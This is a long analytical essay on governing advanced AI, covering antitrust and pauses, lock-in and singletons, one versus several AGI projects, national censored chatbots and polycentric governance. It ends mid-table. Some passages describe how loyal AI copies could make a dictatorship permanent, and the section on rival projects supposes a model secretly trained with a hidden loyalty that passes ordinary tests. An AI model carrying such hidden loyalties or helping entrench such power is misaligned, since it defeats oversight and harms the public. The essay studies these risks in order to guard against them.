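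On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law generally forbids agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, someone worried about a catastrophe could welcome the slowdown as cooperation, while a subscriber who wants a better chatbot could see it as collusion.

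Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Scientists have sometimes paused research on their own. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. AI companies have far more revenue at stake, so a voluntary pause would be harder to sustain even if antitrust law allowed it.

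A law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier companies, with evaluators working inside them. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

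However, an American law could not make developers in China wait. If they used the 60 to 90 days to catch up, each country might prefer that only the other slowed down. This would be a prisoner's dilemma rather than a simple coordination failure, and assurances alone wouldn't solve it.

Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods explains why an agreement can be harder to enforce when many countries take part. In a two-country agreement, each side can threaten to stop complying if the other cheats, and the threat is often believable. When there are many countries, abandoning the agreement to punish one cheat may hurt the others more than continuing to comply. For example, other countries implemented the Kyoto Protocol on climate change even after the United States refused to ratify it.

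Slowing AI development now would mainly require agreement between the United States and China, the two countries at the frontier. If ten regions had frontier models, all ten might have to agree. Regional models that stayed behind the frontier would not make agreement harder.

Governments have escaped a similar dilemma before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, had ratified it. Members then restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later amendments compensated poorer countries for the cost of complying. These terms made joining better than staying out, provided that enough others joined.

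An AI agreement could copy parts of this design. It might take effect only when countries with most of the world's AI computing power had joined, and members could refuse to sell advanced chips to the rest. That threat would work better against a country that depends on imported chips than against China, which makes some of its own. Members would also need a way to check that nobody was secretly training a stronger model, since a company that reported a 90-day wait could keep working in a data centre hidden from inspectors.

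## Concentrated power and permanent lock-in of values

Any authority able to find and shut down secret data centres in any country would be powerful enough to worry about. The arrangements that make coordination easiest also make it easier for one group to take control permanently.

### Lock-in and the singleton

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines lock-in more exactly than "extremely hard to reverse". In its definition, a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a certain moment if there was genuine uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. Human extinction counts, and so does a world in which every powerful actor holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely ever to adopt others.

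By this definition, lock-in can be good. A permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation would count, and most people would welcome it. The definition also doesn't distinguish a ruler's rash choice from the view a society settles on after centuries of thought. The danger is that someone locks in bad values, or values that nobody has had time to examine.

The most extreme concentration of power is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic that let its regions live very differently.

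Bostrom would count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to accept fundamentally the same values, even without a single ruler or machine. Twenty regional models that all taught the same values could therefore move the world closer to a singleton than one global model that answered differently in different places.

### How AI could make a regime last

No government has lasted more than a small part of human history. *AGI and Lock-in* describes what has ended or changed regimes and how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove each cause. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

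| Cause of change | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A power that dominates the world has no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and their owners can keep copies |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant regime could absorb the change or stop the research |
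| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it succeed | Loyal AI could replace soldiers and officials |

The regime would first have to record its values. A written constitution leaves gaps, but AI systems could learn the founders' views in detail and judge cases the founders never imagined. Keeping several copies of these systems would protect them from accidental damage. If each copy of the data has a 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three independent copies fails only 0.03 percent of the time, and the failure rate falls quickly as more copies are added.

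The systems might also change their views as they learn. To prevent this, the regime could restart an original version for each important decision, or take a majority vote among versions with different experiences. It could then use surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival power.

All of this assumes that somebody has solved alignment well enough to make AI loyal to its owner. Better alignment therefore makes this particular danger worse, because a dictator whose AI might disobey is more vulnerable than one whose AI is perfectly loyal.

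Forethought argues that such regimes are feasible, not that anyone will build one. It is most confident that one could last for millions of years on Earth, because a regime willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most sources of change. Some of the causes in the table may matter less than they seem. For example, Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

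In a world of many independent countries, foreign influence can still change a country, even without an invasion. Bostrom notes that a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or import ideas and technology from abroad. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. If a singleton went wrong, people living under it would have no outside society to compare it with.

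### Why power is easier to seize with fewer developers

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compare having one Western AGI project with having several competing ones. They expect a single project to concentrate power more, mainly for three reasons.

Competitors can expose abuse. Suppose a few engineers secretly train a model to later help their director seize power, while behaving normally in every ordinary test. Experts at a rival company might discover this hidden loyalty, and they would gain by publishing it. If all the experts work for the same project, outsiders are much less likely to find it.

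Competition also spreads access to the best AI systems, because companies that compete for customers have a reason to sell them quickly and cheaply. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and courts, journalists and opposition parties would then have to supervise a government whose AI was much better than theirs.

The third reason is that a government can work more closely with one project than with five. A president has limited time, and five companies have five sets of managers who might refuse an illegal order. With one project, the government and the developer could come to act as a single centre of power.

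A dominant model can also narrow people's values without anyone seizing power. If most of the world's teenagers asked the same model about marriage, religion and work, a slight slant in its answers could affect a whole generation. People could still change their minds, so this wouldn't be lock-in on its own. But it could leave fewer people with the values or experience to object if someone later tried to make the result permanent.

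The market might reduce the number of leading developers even if no government wants a monopoly, because each generation of models has cost more to train. Forethought replies that high costs lead to few suppliers, but not necessarily one. Suppose a leading model costs $100 billion to build and the market is worth $250 billion. Two equal companies would each earn $125 billion and make a profit. A third would reduce each company's share to about $83 billion, so it would probably stay out. Price competition could shrink the market further, while antitrust law and the benefits of innovation could help more companies survive.

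A greater worry is that the leading developer uses AI to speed up its own research and leaves its competitors behind. Forethought suggests requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Selling weights would keep competitors closer, but each sale would create another copy that thieves could steal.

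These checks come from rival developers at the frontier. A second frontier company restrains the first even if both sell identical products in every country, while fifty regional models adapted from an old version of Llama do little to restrain a company with a far more capable system.

### The case for one project

The best argument for centralising is that several developers create dangers for one another. With no Western competitor, a single project would have less reason to skip tests and could pause when its models became dangerous. It could also concentrate its security staff on fewer systems and withhold a model that could help someone build a weapon. Bostrom similarly argues that a good singleton could prevent arms races that independent states might be unable to stop.

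Forethought accepts that one project would probably reduce racing within the West, but isn't sure by how much. Teams within the project might still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Companies also sometimes compete to look safer by publishing safety research or testing each other's systems.

Merging American AI projects could ease or worsen the race with China. If the United States combined its companies' computing power and extended a six-month lead to ten months, it would have four more months to spend on testing. But China might respond by merging its own projects, which could shorten the lead to three months. A merged American project could also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause near the end of the race.

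Security involves a similar trade-off. One project has fewer systems to guard and could get more government help, but it is a more valuable target. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive to steal the weights.

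Forethought thinks it's "very unclear" whether centralising would be good. Its best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful, because the added danger from concentrated power outweighs the benefits. That guess depends on how likely Forethought thinks other disasters are. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and says many others put it higher.

Two people can agree on how much centralising AI would change each risk and still disagree about whether to do it, because they start from different estimates of the risk from misaligned AI. Suppose, for illustration, that centralising removes a tenth of that risk but adds two percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 8 percent would expect it to fall by only 0.8 points, and would reject the plan. Someone who puts it at 40 percent would expect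 it to fall by 4 points, and would accept the plan.

Forethought lists several other ways in which it could be wrong:

- Governments might be unable to secure several projects well enough.
- Regulation might fail to control racing between Western companies.
- China might not speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks computing power.
- A single project might turn out to have reliable checks on its power.
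- A good version of one project might be achievable, or the achievable versions of several might be bad.
- Centralisation might be inevitable, in which case it would be better to plan for it.

The fourth point is the hardest to judge, because the checks have to work against people who control very powerful AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a risk-measurement team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a response plan for power grabs inside the project. These measures would help more against a rogue employee than against the project's leader, who might be able to dismiss the auditors or ignore the plan. Someone outside the project would therefore need a way to stop it.

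Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen. One of its suggestions is a mixture in which a central project does only the pretraining and safety testing, then shares models nearly as capable as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. This closely resembles one base model with many local versions. It would spread control over the finished products, but they would all inherit the base model's flaws. The central project would also still have the most capable model.

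### A project shared between countries

In 2026 Forethought published *An international project to develop AGI*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a way to keep the advantages of a monopoly without giving one country control. He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are included because the world depends on them for making advanced chips.

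Members would agree not to train models above a set amount of computing power without the project's approval. Half of its data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down, and each country would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, so that no country could take all of them. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty, as long as they didn't train powerful models without permission or attack members.

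Voting power depends on ownership. The United States would own 52 percent, the other founders would share 15 percent, and countries in good standing would get 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes. The proposal's summary also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade five others. The draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States could make major decisions alone if companies, which couldn't vote, bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares. The United States would then hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes, or 67.5 percent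 of the vote.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI could quickly improve itself, the first project to build it might gain such a large advantage that it became a world government in practice. The case for sharing control is that several governments with real votes could then stop any one of them from using the project to rule the rest. Forethought adds that the arrangement should be temporary, since people could design a better one after more thought and with AI's help.

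Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a worldwide democracy. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. But the founding members contain just under a tenth of humanity, and Forethought admits that most people would have too little say. An Indian or Nigerian might reasonably see a coalition of rich countries as the kind of concentrated power it's supposed to prevent.

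This proposal addresses a different question from Forethought's earlier warning about centralising. The 2024 analysis compares one Western project with several, while the later one compares an international project with an American government project, regulated companies and a project led by the United Nations. MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly modest and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

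### Whether rival AI systems would stay balanced

Several powerful AI systems protect against domination only if none of them can overpower the rest. One reason to expect such a balance is that weaker parties can join forces. Suppose five countries have frontier AI and one is slightly ahead. It might defeat any one of the others, but not all four together. That gives the four a reason to ally before it pulls further ahead. European states repeatedly formed alliances against the strongest among them, including France under Louis XIV and Napoleon.

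The alliance works only if the leader can't outgrow it. Say every developer's capability doubles every d months, and the leader is L months ahead of n equal rivals. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as each rival, and all of them together can match it only if

L ≤ d × log₂ n

If capability doubles every six months, four rivals together can match a leader that is up to a year ahead. But if AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to two weeks, a lead of just over a month would be enough to beat all four combined. Having thirty rivals instead of four would only raise the required lead from two doublings to about five, so the speed of progress matters more than the exact number of rivals.

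Most national models are too far behind to provide even this limited protection. If thirty of them were two years behind and capability doubled every six months, each would have a sixteenth of the leader's capability, and together they would have almost twice the leader's. If capability doubled every four months, together they would have less than half. Adding up their capabilities also overstates the alliance's strength, because thirty weak models can't simply combine into one strong one.

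But countries have other kinds of power. Forethought notes that they could demand access to the leader's model by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands has no leading AI model, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, which gives the country more influence over a frontier project than a Dutch-language chatbot would.

A lasting balance would have one large advantage for safety. If the first powerful AI became a singleton, its developers would have to get its values right the first time. With several systems, people could learn from an early failure and build the next system better. The other systems could also contain one that went wrong, as long as most of them were reliable and defence was at least as easy as attack. The second condition might hold for many cyberattacks but would probably fail for a contagious pathogen.

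Even a stable balance of power could gradually destroy the values people want to protect. Suppose two AI-run economies start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year. The other spends part of its income on caring for people and grows by 8 percent. Even if nobody attacks it, the second has only 29 percent of their combined wealth after 50 years and 14 percent after 100. Bostrom lists the ability to stop this kind of evolution as an advantage of a singleton. Independent countries could also stop it by agreeing on rules that removed the growth advantage, if they could enforce them.

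The balance might also end in war. Forethought warns that countries outside the leading project might steal its weights, cut corners on safety or bomb its data centres if they feared the project would become a world government. They would have less to lose by attacking as the leader seemed to get closer to permanent victory. An attack might restore the balance, but if it failed, a single winner could be left in control of what remained.

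The United States and the Soviet Union maintained a nuclear balance for four decades without a direct war, so rivalry between great powers can be stable for a long time. But neither side could hope to double its strength in two weeks. If AI progress is slow enough for lagging powers to catch up with the leader, several independent powers are probably safer than one. If progress is very fast, the number of powers at the start may have little effect on how many remain.

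### An experiment with disagreeing agents

Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*). They suggest building AI agents with different goals, so that if one becomes harmful, the others can counteract it.

They tested the idea in ten debates on ethical questions, such as euthanasia and whether to protect nature even if humans must sacrifice a lot. One group had mostly commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and a human expert who tried to provoke them. The other group had open models, two of which had instructions to argue for aggressive or extreme positions. The agents took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row.

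The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,029 comments. It measures changes of opinion by combining shifts in a comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity. The commercial group rarely changed its opinions, while the open group often did. The comments formed at most about five clusters of similar opinions in the commercial group and more than twelve in the open group.

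King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the open group as "a more resilient ecosystem". But the experiment didn't measure resilience, because the agents only talked and none of them prevented another from doing harm. Some open models agreed with the extremists, which suggests that agents that accept correction can also be persuaded to adopt harmful views. A useful test would give one agent a harmful task and measure how often the others stopped it.

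The comparison between the groups is also unreliable. The open group faced two AI provocateurs, while the commercial group faced one human, so the type of model wasn't the only difference. The "proprietary" group included Meta's LLaMA, whose weights anyone can download. The models are now several generations old.

The mathematical argument is narrower than it sounds. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues show that predicting whether an AI agent's behaviour will settle down is equivalent to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No method can do this for every possible program, but engineers can still prove useful things about particular ones. The researchers also calculate that the chance of all agents turning harmful falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. This calculation treats the agents as independent, but current models share too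 many errors for that to be a safe assumption.

### A loyal model in each country

Regional models could prevent any one government from controlling the world's AI but still give each government more control over its own people. In February 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI would adapt it to the local dialect, political outlook and limits on speech. Someone who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

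G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and he leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. Regardless of what the chatbot ends up doing, his roles put influence over it close to the people who already control the country's security and much of its money.

OpenAI planned to keep offering the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE and to tell users when local law restricted an answer. That would be an important protection, because users who see a warning know to look elsewhere. Users of a model trained to favour the monarchy might get no such warning. The reporting on this plan relied partly on anonymous sources, and the parties were still working out the details, so it's better evidence of what a government might want than of what any chatbot now does.

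China has gone much further in law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could incite people to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse and 500 that they shouldn't. A model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first list and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second list covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so to comply, a model has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

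When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, it declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can at least see a refusal. But if a student who has never heard of the killings asks for a history of modern Beijing and the answer leaves out 1989, they can't tell that anything is missing. Slant can be just as hard to notice. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Chinese models were willing to describe human rights activists, but did so less favourably than American models.

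Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the American company Perplexity could retrain it to undo the censorship and answer such questions. Perplexity released the result a month later, but a Chinese company still couldn't legally offer that version to the public in China. Open weights also allow others to remove safeguards.

Suppose thirty equally large countries each allow only their own model, and each model is loyal to its country's government. Competition authorities often measure market concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

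| Arrangement | Score worldwide | Score in each country |
|---|---|---|
| One global model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Four global models with equal shares | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Thirty national models, foreign ones banned | 333 | 10,000 |
| Thirty national models with 40% at home, four global models sharing the rest | 953 | 2,500 |

The third arrangement looks very diverse across countries, but each citizen faces a monopoly. The fourth is much less concentrated than a single global model, both within each country and worldwide. National models can therefore add to people's choices, as long as governments don't use them to replace all the others.

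The score can also miss a monopoly over what models may output. China has many competing AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so its market could score fairly well, but they must all follow the same political rules when they serve the Chinese public. This danger depends less on the number of companies than on whether one authority can instruct them all.

AI agents loyal to a government may be a greater danger than control over what people read, because they could eventually do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials. Rulers have always depended on these people, who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If thirty governments had such agents, perhaps none could conquer the world, but each might be almost impossible to remove from within.

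If one country became a dictatorship, other countries could still take in refugees, restrict trade or broadcast news into it, none of which would be possible under a worldwide dictatorship. These remedies would be weaker if a national AI model filtered the news and agents loyal to the regime guarded the border. If all the remedies failed, the loss would be permanent for the people inside.

A foreign AI supplier can limit concentrated power by refusing to help with a coup or mass arrests. But it could also control an elected government by threatening to withdraw its models, which is one reason countries want their own. A democracy could reduce both risks by using several suppliers and giving courts and parliament access to models that the executive can't alter.

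Governments may find AI harder to censor than social media. Albergotti points out that open models are becoming small enough to run on phones, so dissidents could share versions that answer forbidden questions. That would help people find out what their government hides, but it would do less to restrain a government whose police and army had much more capable AI.

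## Polycentric governance: many centres under shared rules

In polycentric governance, many partly independent centres make rules, taking account of one another under some shared rules. This is meant to avoid two risks. A single authority over the world's AI could become impossible to remove, and many authorities with nothing in common could leave everyone exposed to the most careless one.

### Many centres are not enough

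The idea comes from an argument about American cities. Reformers in the 1950s complained that a typical metropolitan area had "too many governments and not enough government", and wanted to merge its overlapping towns, counties and special districts. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) replied that different public services suit organisations of different sizes. A town might run its own parks but need a much larger body to manage a river.

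An area is polycentric if it has many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. These centres work as a system only to the extent that they respond to competition, cooperate, or take their disputes to a central body. McGinnis, a political scientist, stresses that having many centres does not guarantee an orderly result. Three towns that each pump as much groundwater as they like have fragmented government. If they agree on limits, read each other's meters and accept a court's decision when they disagree, they have something closer to polycentric governance.

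In a polycentric system, the centres have authority of their own. This also distinguishes polycentric governance from ordinary decentralisation, in which a central authority delegates some of its power and can take it back.

A decade later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom explained that he and his co-authors had used "political" to mean "government". Researchers now also include companies and community groups. In *Governing Complexity*, Carlisle (2018) counts any body that makes rules in its field with considerable independence as a centre. OpenAI would qualify, since it decides how its models behave in most of the world. A university that adapts a model under rules that others write would have only a supporting role.

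### The conditions for success

Carlisle developed a model of polycentric governance with Rebecca Gruby, for natural resources such as fisheries. In their model, a polycentric system has overlapping centres with some real autonomy, and these centres take account of one another. Seven further conditions make it more likely to work:

- The centres try different rules.
- They exist at several levels, and some cut across borders, as a river authority does.
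- Their authority extends as far as the problem.
- Some general rules apply to everyone.
- The centres have ways to deliberate and learn from each other.
- People can hold decision-makers to account.
- There are several ways to settle disputes, including informal ones.

The third condition explains why Pasadena couldn't solve its smog problem in 1961, however well it was governed. Much of what caused the smog lay outside the city's boundaries.

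Autonomy has to exist in practice as well as in law. A national government can give a local body formal independence and still control it through funding or burdensome reporting requirements. Carlisle says nobody has established how much autonomy is enough.

Maine's lobster fishery is an example of local control under shared rules. Local groups of fishers, known as harbour gangs, control who may fish and make many of the everyday rules. State law protects the breeding stock, and state regulators have stepped in when local failures threatened the fishery. With these protections, the fishers can disagree about a lot without destroying the lobster population.

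### Evidence from police forces and shared resources

In the 1970s, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared large and small police forces that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis. Other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. None of them found a large, centralised force that outperformed the smaller ones across several measures. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, separate forces rarely duplicated each other's services.

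For radio communications and crime laboratories, however, areas with only a few providers were more efficient. A town could therefore do well with its own patrol officers and a shared laboratory.

A small country could decide which tests an AI model must pass and pay a foreign institute to run them. Researchers on polycentric governance call choosing the tests "provision" and running them "production". Separating the two would help countries that have views about acceptable risk but no secure laboratory to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

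The police studies are weaker evidence about who should set limits on dangerous models. A bad police force mainly harms its own town. American forces also operate under state and federal law, so the studies compared ways to organise a service within a country that already had courts and a constitution.

Elinor Ostrom later studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for others. In Nepal, researchers compared farmer-run irrigation systems with government-run ones, and eventually built a database of 229 systems. The farmer-run systems generally produced more rice, distributed water more equally and stayed in better repair.

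Forests provide evidence about monitoring. A comparison of 163 forests found no significant difference in density between those that governments had legally protected and the rest. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, however, groups that monitored more tended to have denser forests. But people may guard a forest more carefully when it is in good condition, so the study doesn't prove that monitoring made the forests denser.

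Laboratory experiments can separate cause from effect better. In one design, eight people could each invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. The group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64, and the players invested even more. They cooperated much better once they could talk face to face, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the maximum after paying the fines.

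In a related experiment in Colombia, researchers limited how much villagers in five communities could take from an imaginary forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. These villagers took more than villagers elsewhere who had no limit but could talk to each other. An AI agreement that governments help to write might likewise work better than one that a superpower imposes and rarely checks, though governments have more reasons to lie than the villagers did.

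In 1990 Elinor Ostrom published eight design principles that long-lasting institutions for shared resources tended to follow. She drew them from existing case studies of successes and failures. They include clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and increase for repeat offenders. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, scored 91 studies by how well they supported the principles, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (strongly). The average was 3.73. Nine mainly theoretical works averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theory rather than field evidence.

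Cox and colleagues then examined 77 individual cases to see which principles were associated with success. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. All but the eighth were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the eighth was significant at 10 percent. That principle, which recommends several layers of organisation for resources that form part of a larger system, is the closest to polycentric governance. The evidence is therefore stronger for well-run local institutions than for arrangements that connect them.

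### Climate policy as a closer comparison

Most empirical research on polycentric governance concerns local or regional resources. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2023) notes that researchers often study water and marine systems, where several centres share a river basin or ecosystem. Climate change is a closer comparison for AI because the harm crosses every border and some of it is irreversible.

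Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own emissions targets and report their progress under common rules. Many cities, states and companies have added targets of their own. Nearly every country has taken part, whereas the earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for richer ones. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the rest carried on without it, which is evidence of resilience.

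The results for the climate are less encouraging. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024, nine years after the agreement. They might have been higher without it, and nobody knows whether governments would have obeyed a stricter treaty. But participation is much easier to achieve than sufficient cuts. *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019) reports that many polycentric systems are struggling to keep up with the pace and scale of social and environmental change.

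A few laggards also do less damage to climate policy than to efforts to contain dangerous AI. If one country in twenty ignores its target, the others' cuts still reduce warming, but the restraint of nineteen AI developers can't make up for a twentieth publishing a model that helps people make pandemic viruses.

### Who holds the power

*The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* criticises the theory of polycentric governance for its weak treatment of power. A powerful member can, without breaking any rules, decide who attends a meeting, what counts as evidence and which disputes get a hearing. Diagrams of polycentric governance usually show many centres connected by arrows, which can make them look like equals.

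Carlisle accepts that powerful interests can capture the forums where centres are supposed to learn from each other. His case study is the Northern Reef of Palau, a small Pacific island nation. Village communities used to govern fishing there, but state and national governments and conservation groups now share the work. The new system has more centres, yet it doesn't deliver all the advantages the theory predicts. Higher levels of government gained authority partly at the expense of local autonomy and traditional leaders.

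Having many centres can also make it hard to know whom to blame. Carlisle describes a study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar duties. Each could neglect its work, hoping another would do it, and citizens couldn't easily tell which had failed. The same could easily happen with AI. If a regional chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, its developer could blame the base model, the base model's developer could blame the local training, and the health ministry could blame both.

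Others argue that several levels of government make abuse harder, because someone who captures one level still faces the rest. Both effects are plausible. Overlap helps when a second body has the information and authority to overrule the first, and does harm when each body can assume that the other is checking.

Power in AI is very unequal. A country may have a national model, a regulator and a seat at every international meeting, and still depend on American chips and on open weights from Meta or Alibaba. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a polycentric system in which people, governments, companies and advanced AI systems check one another's power. They acknowledge that it relies on liberal-democratic states, whose institutions can distribute power. They say that how it would work in authoritarian states is a separate question, which is a large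 exception for anyone who hopes to include China.

### Where the lessons stop

Carlisle and Gruby limit their claims about the model to natural resources. Some of its logic applies to AI, because countries that use AI also have different needs and limited knowledge, and can learn from one another's mistakes. But several of its features help fishing communities only because those communities can try again after a failure.

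Penalties can increase with each offence. A fisher who takes too many lobsters, for example, might get a warning, then a fine, then a ban. This forgives honest mistakes and saves severe punishments for people who keep cheating. It would make no sense for a laboratory that published a model capable of causing a pandemic, because a single offence could be catastrophic. Regulators could still use gradual penalties for earlier failings, such as late test reports or careless storage of weights.

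Fishers also suffer some of the harm when they ruin a fishery, and they can often see each other's boats. But an AI developer may profit from releasing a system that endangers people on another continent, and outsiders can't see what is running in a data centre. Finally, Elinor Ostrom argued that independent authorities protect a coast because they are unlikely to all choose a bad fishing policy at once. Having many authorities doesn't help in the same way if a single bad decision can cause a disaster.

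Polycentric governance therefore suits dangers that show warning signs before they become permanent, but the shared rules have to work the first time against dangers that might become permanent without warning.

### Oates's theorem and its exception

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates set out what is now known as the decentralisation theorem. If a central authority can't provide a service more cheaply and the service's effects stay inside each jurisdiction, people are at least as well off when each jurisdiction gets the level that suits it as when every jurisdiction gets the same level.

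Suppose two regions are deciding how strictly to regulate AI tools that imitate people's voices. Region A has a large film industry and gains $10 million a year from light rules, $8 million from medium rules and $4 million from strict ones. Region B worries more about fraud, so it gains $4 million from light rules, $8 million from medium rules and $10 million from strict ones. If each chooses for itself, A picks light rules, B picks strict ones, and together they gain $20 million a year, compared with at most $16 million under identical rules.

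Now suppose that criminals use the tools available in one region to defraud people in the other. The table gives the regions' combined gains if each step below strict costs the other region nothing, $3 million or $5 million:

| Arrangement | No spillover | $3 million per step | $5 million per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each region chooses freely | $20 million | $14 million | $10 million |
| At least medium everywhere, stricter if a region wishes | $18 million | $15 million | $13 million |
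| Medium everywhere | $16 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| Strict everywhere | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million |

With no spillover, free choice is best, as the theorem predicts. With a moderate spillover, the best arrangement is a common minimum that Region B can exceed. Only the largest spillover justifies strict rules everywhere. A spillover is therefore a reason for some common rule, but not necessarily for the same rule everywhere.

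The regions might also reach a deal without a central authority. When each step costs $3 million, Region B could pay Region A $2.5 million to move from light rules to medium ones, and both would gain. But with twenty regions, each would be tempted to let the others pay.

The theorem compares local choice with uniform rules, but a central authority doesn't have to treat every place alike. If it knew what each region wanted, it could set light rules in A and strict ones in B. An AI company can also vary one global model from country to country. The argument for local control then depends on local people knowing more about their own needs, or having better reasons to act on that knowledge.

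### A test for assigning AI matters

The theorem provides two questions for deciding who should govern an AI matter: how far do its effects spread, and how much do people's preferences differ? The theorem doesn't cover permanent losses, so a third question is whether people can undo a mistake. The table applies all three to some of the cases discussed so far.

| Matter | Do effects cross borders? | Can people undo a mistake? | Do preferences differ? | Who should decide |
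|---|---|---|---|---|
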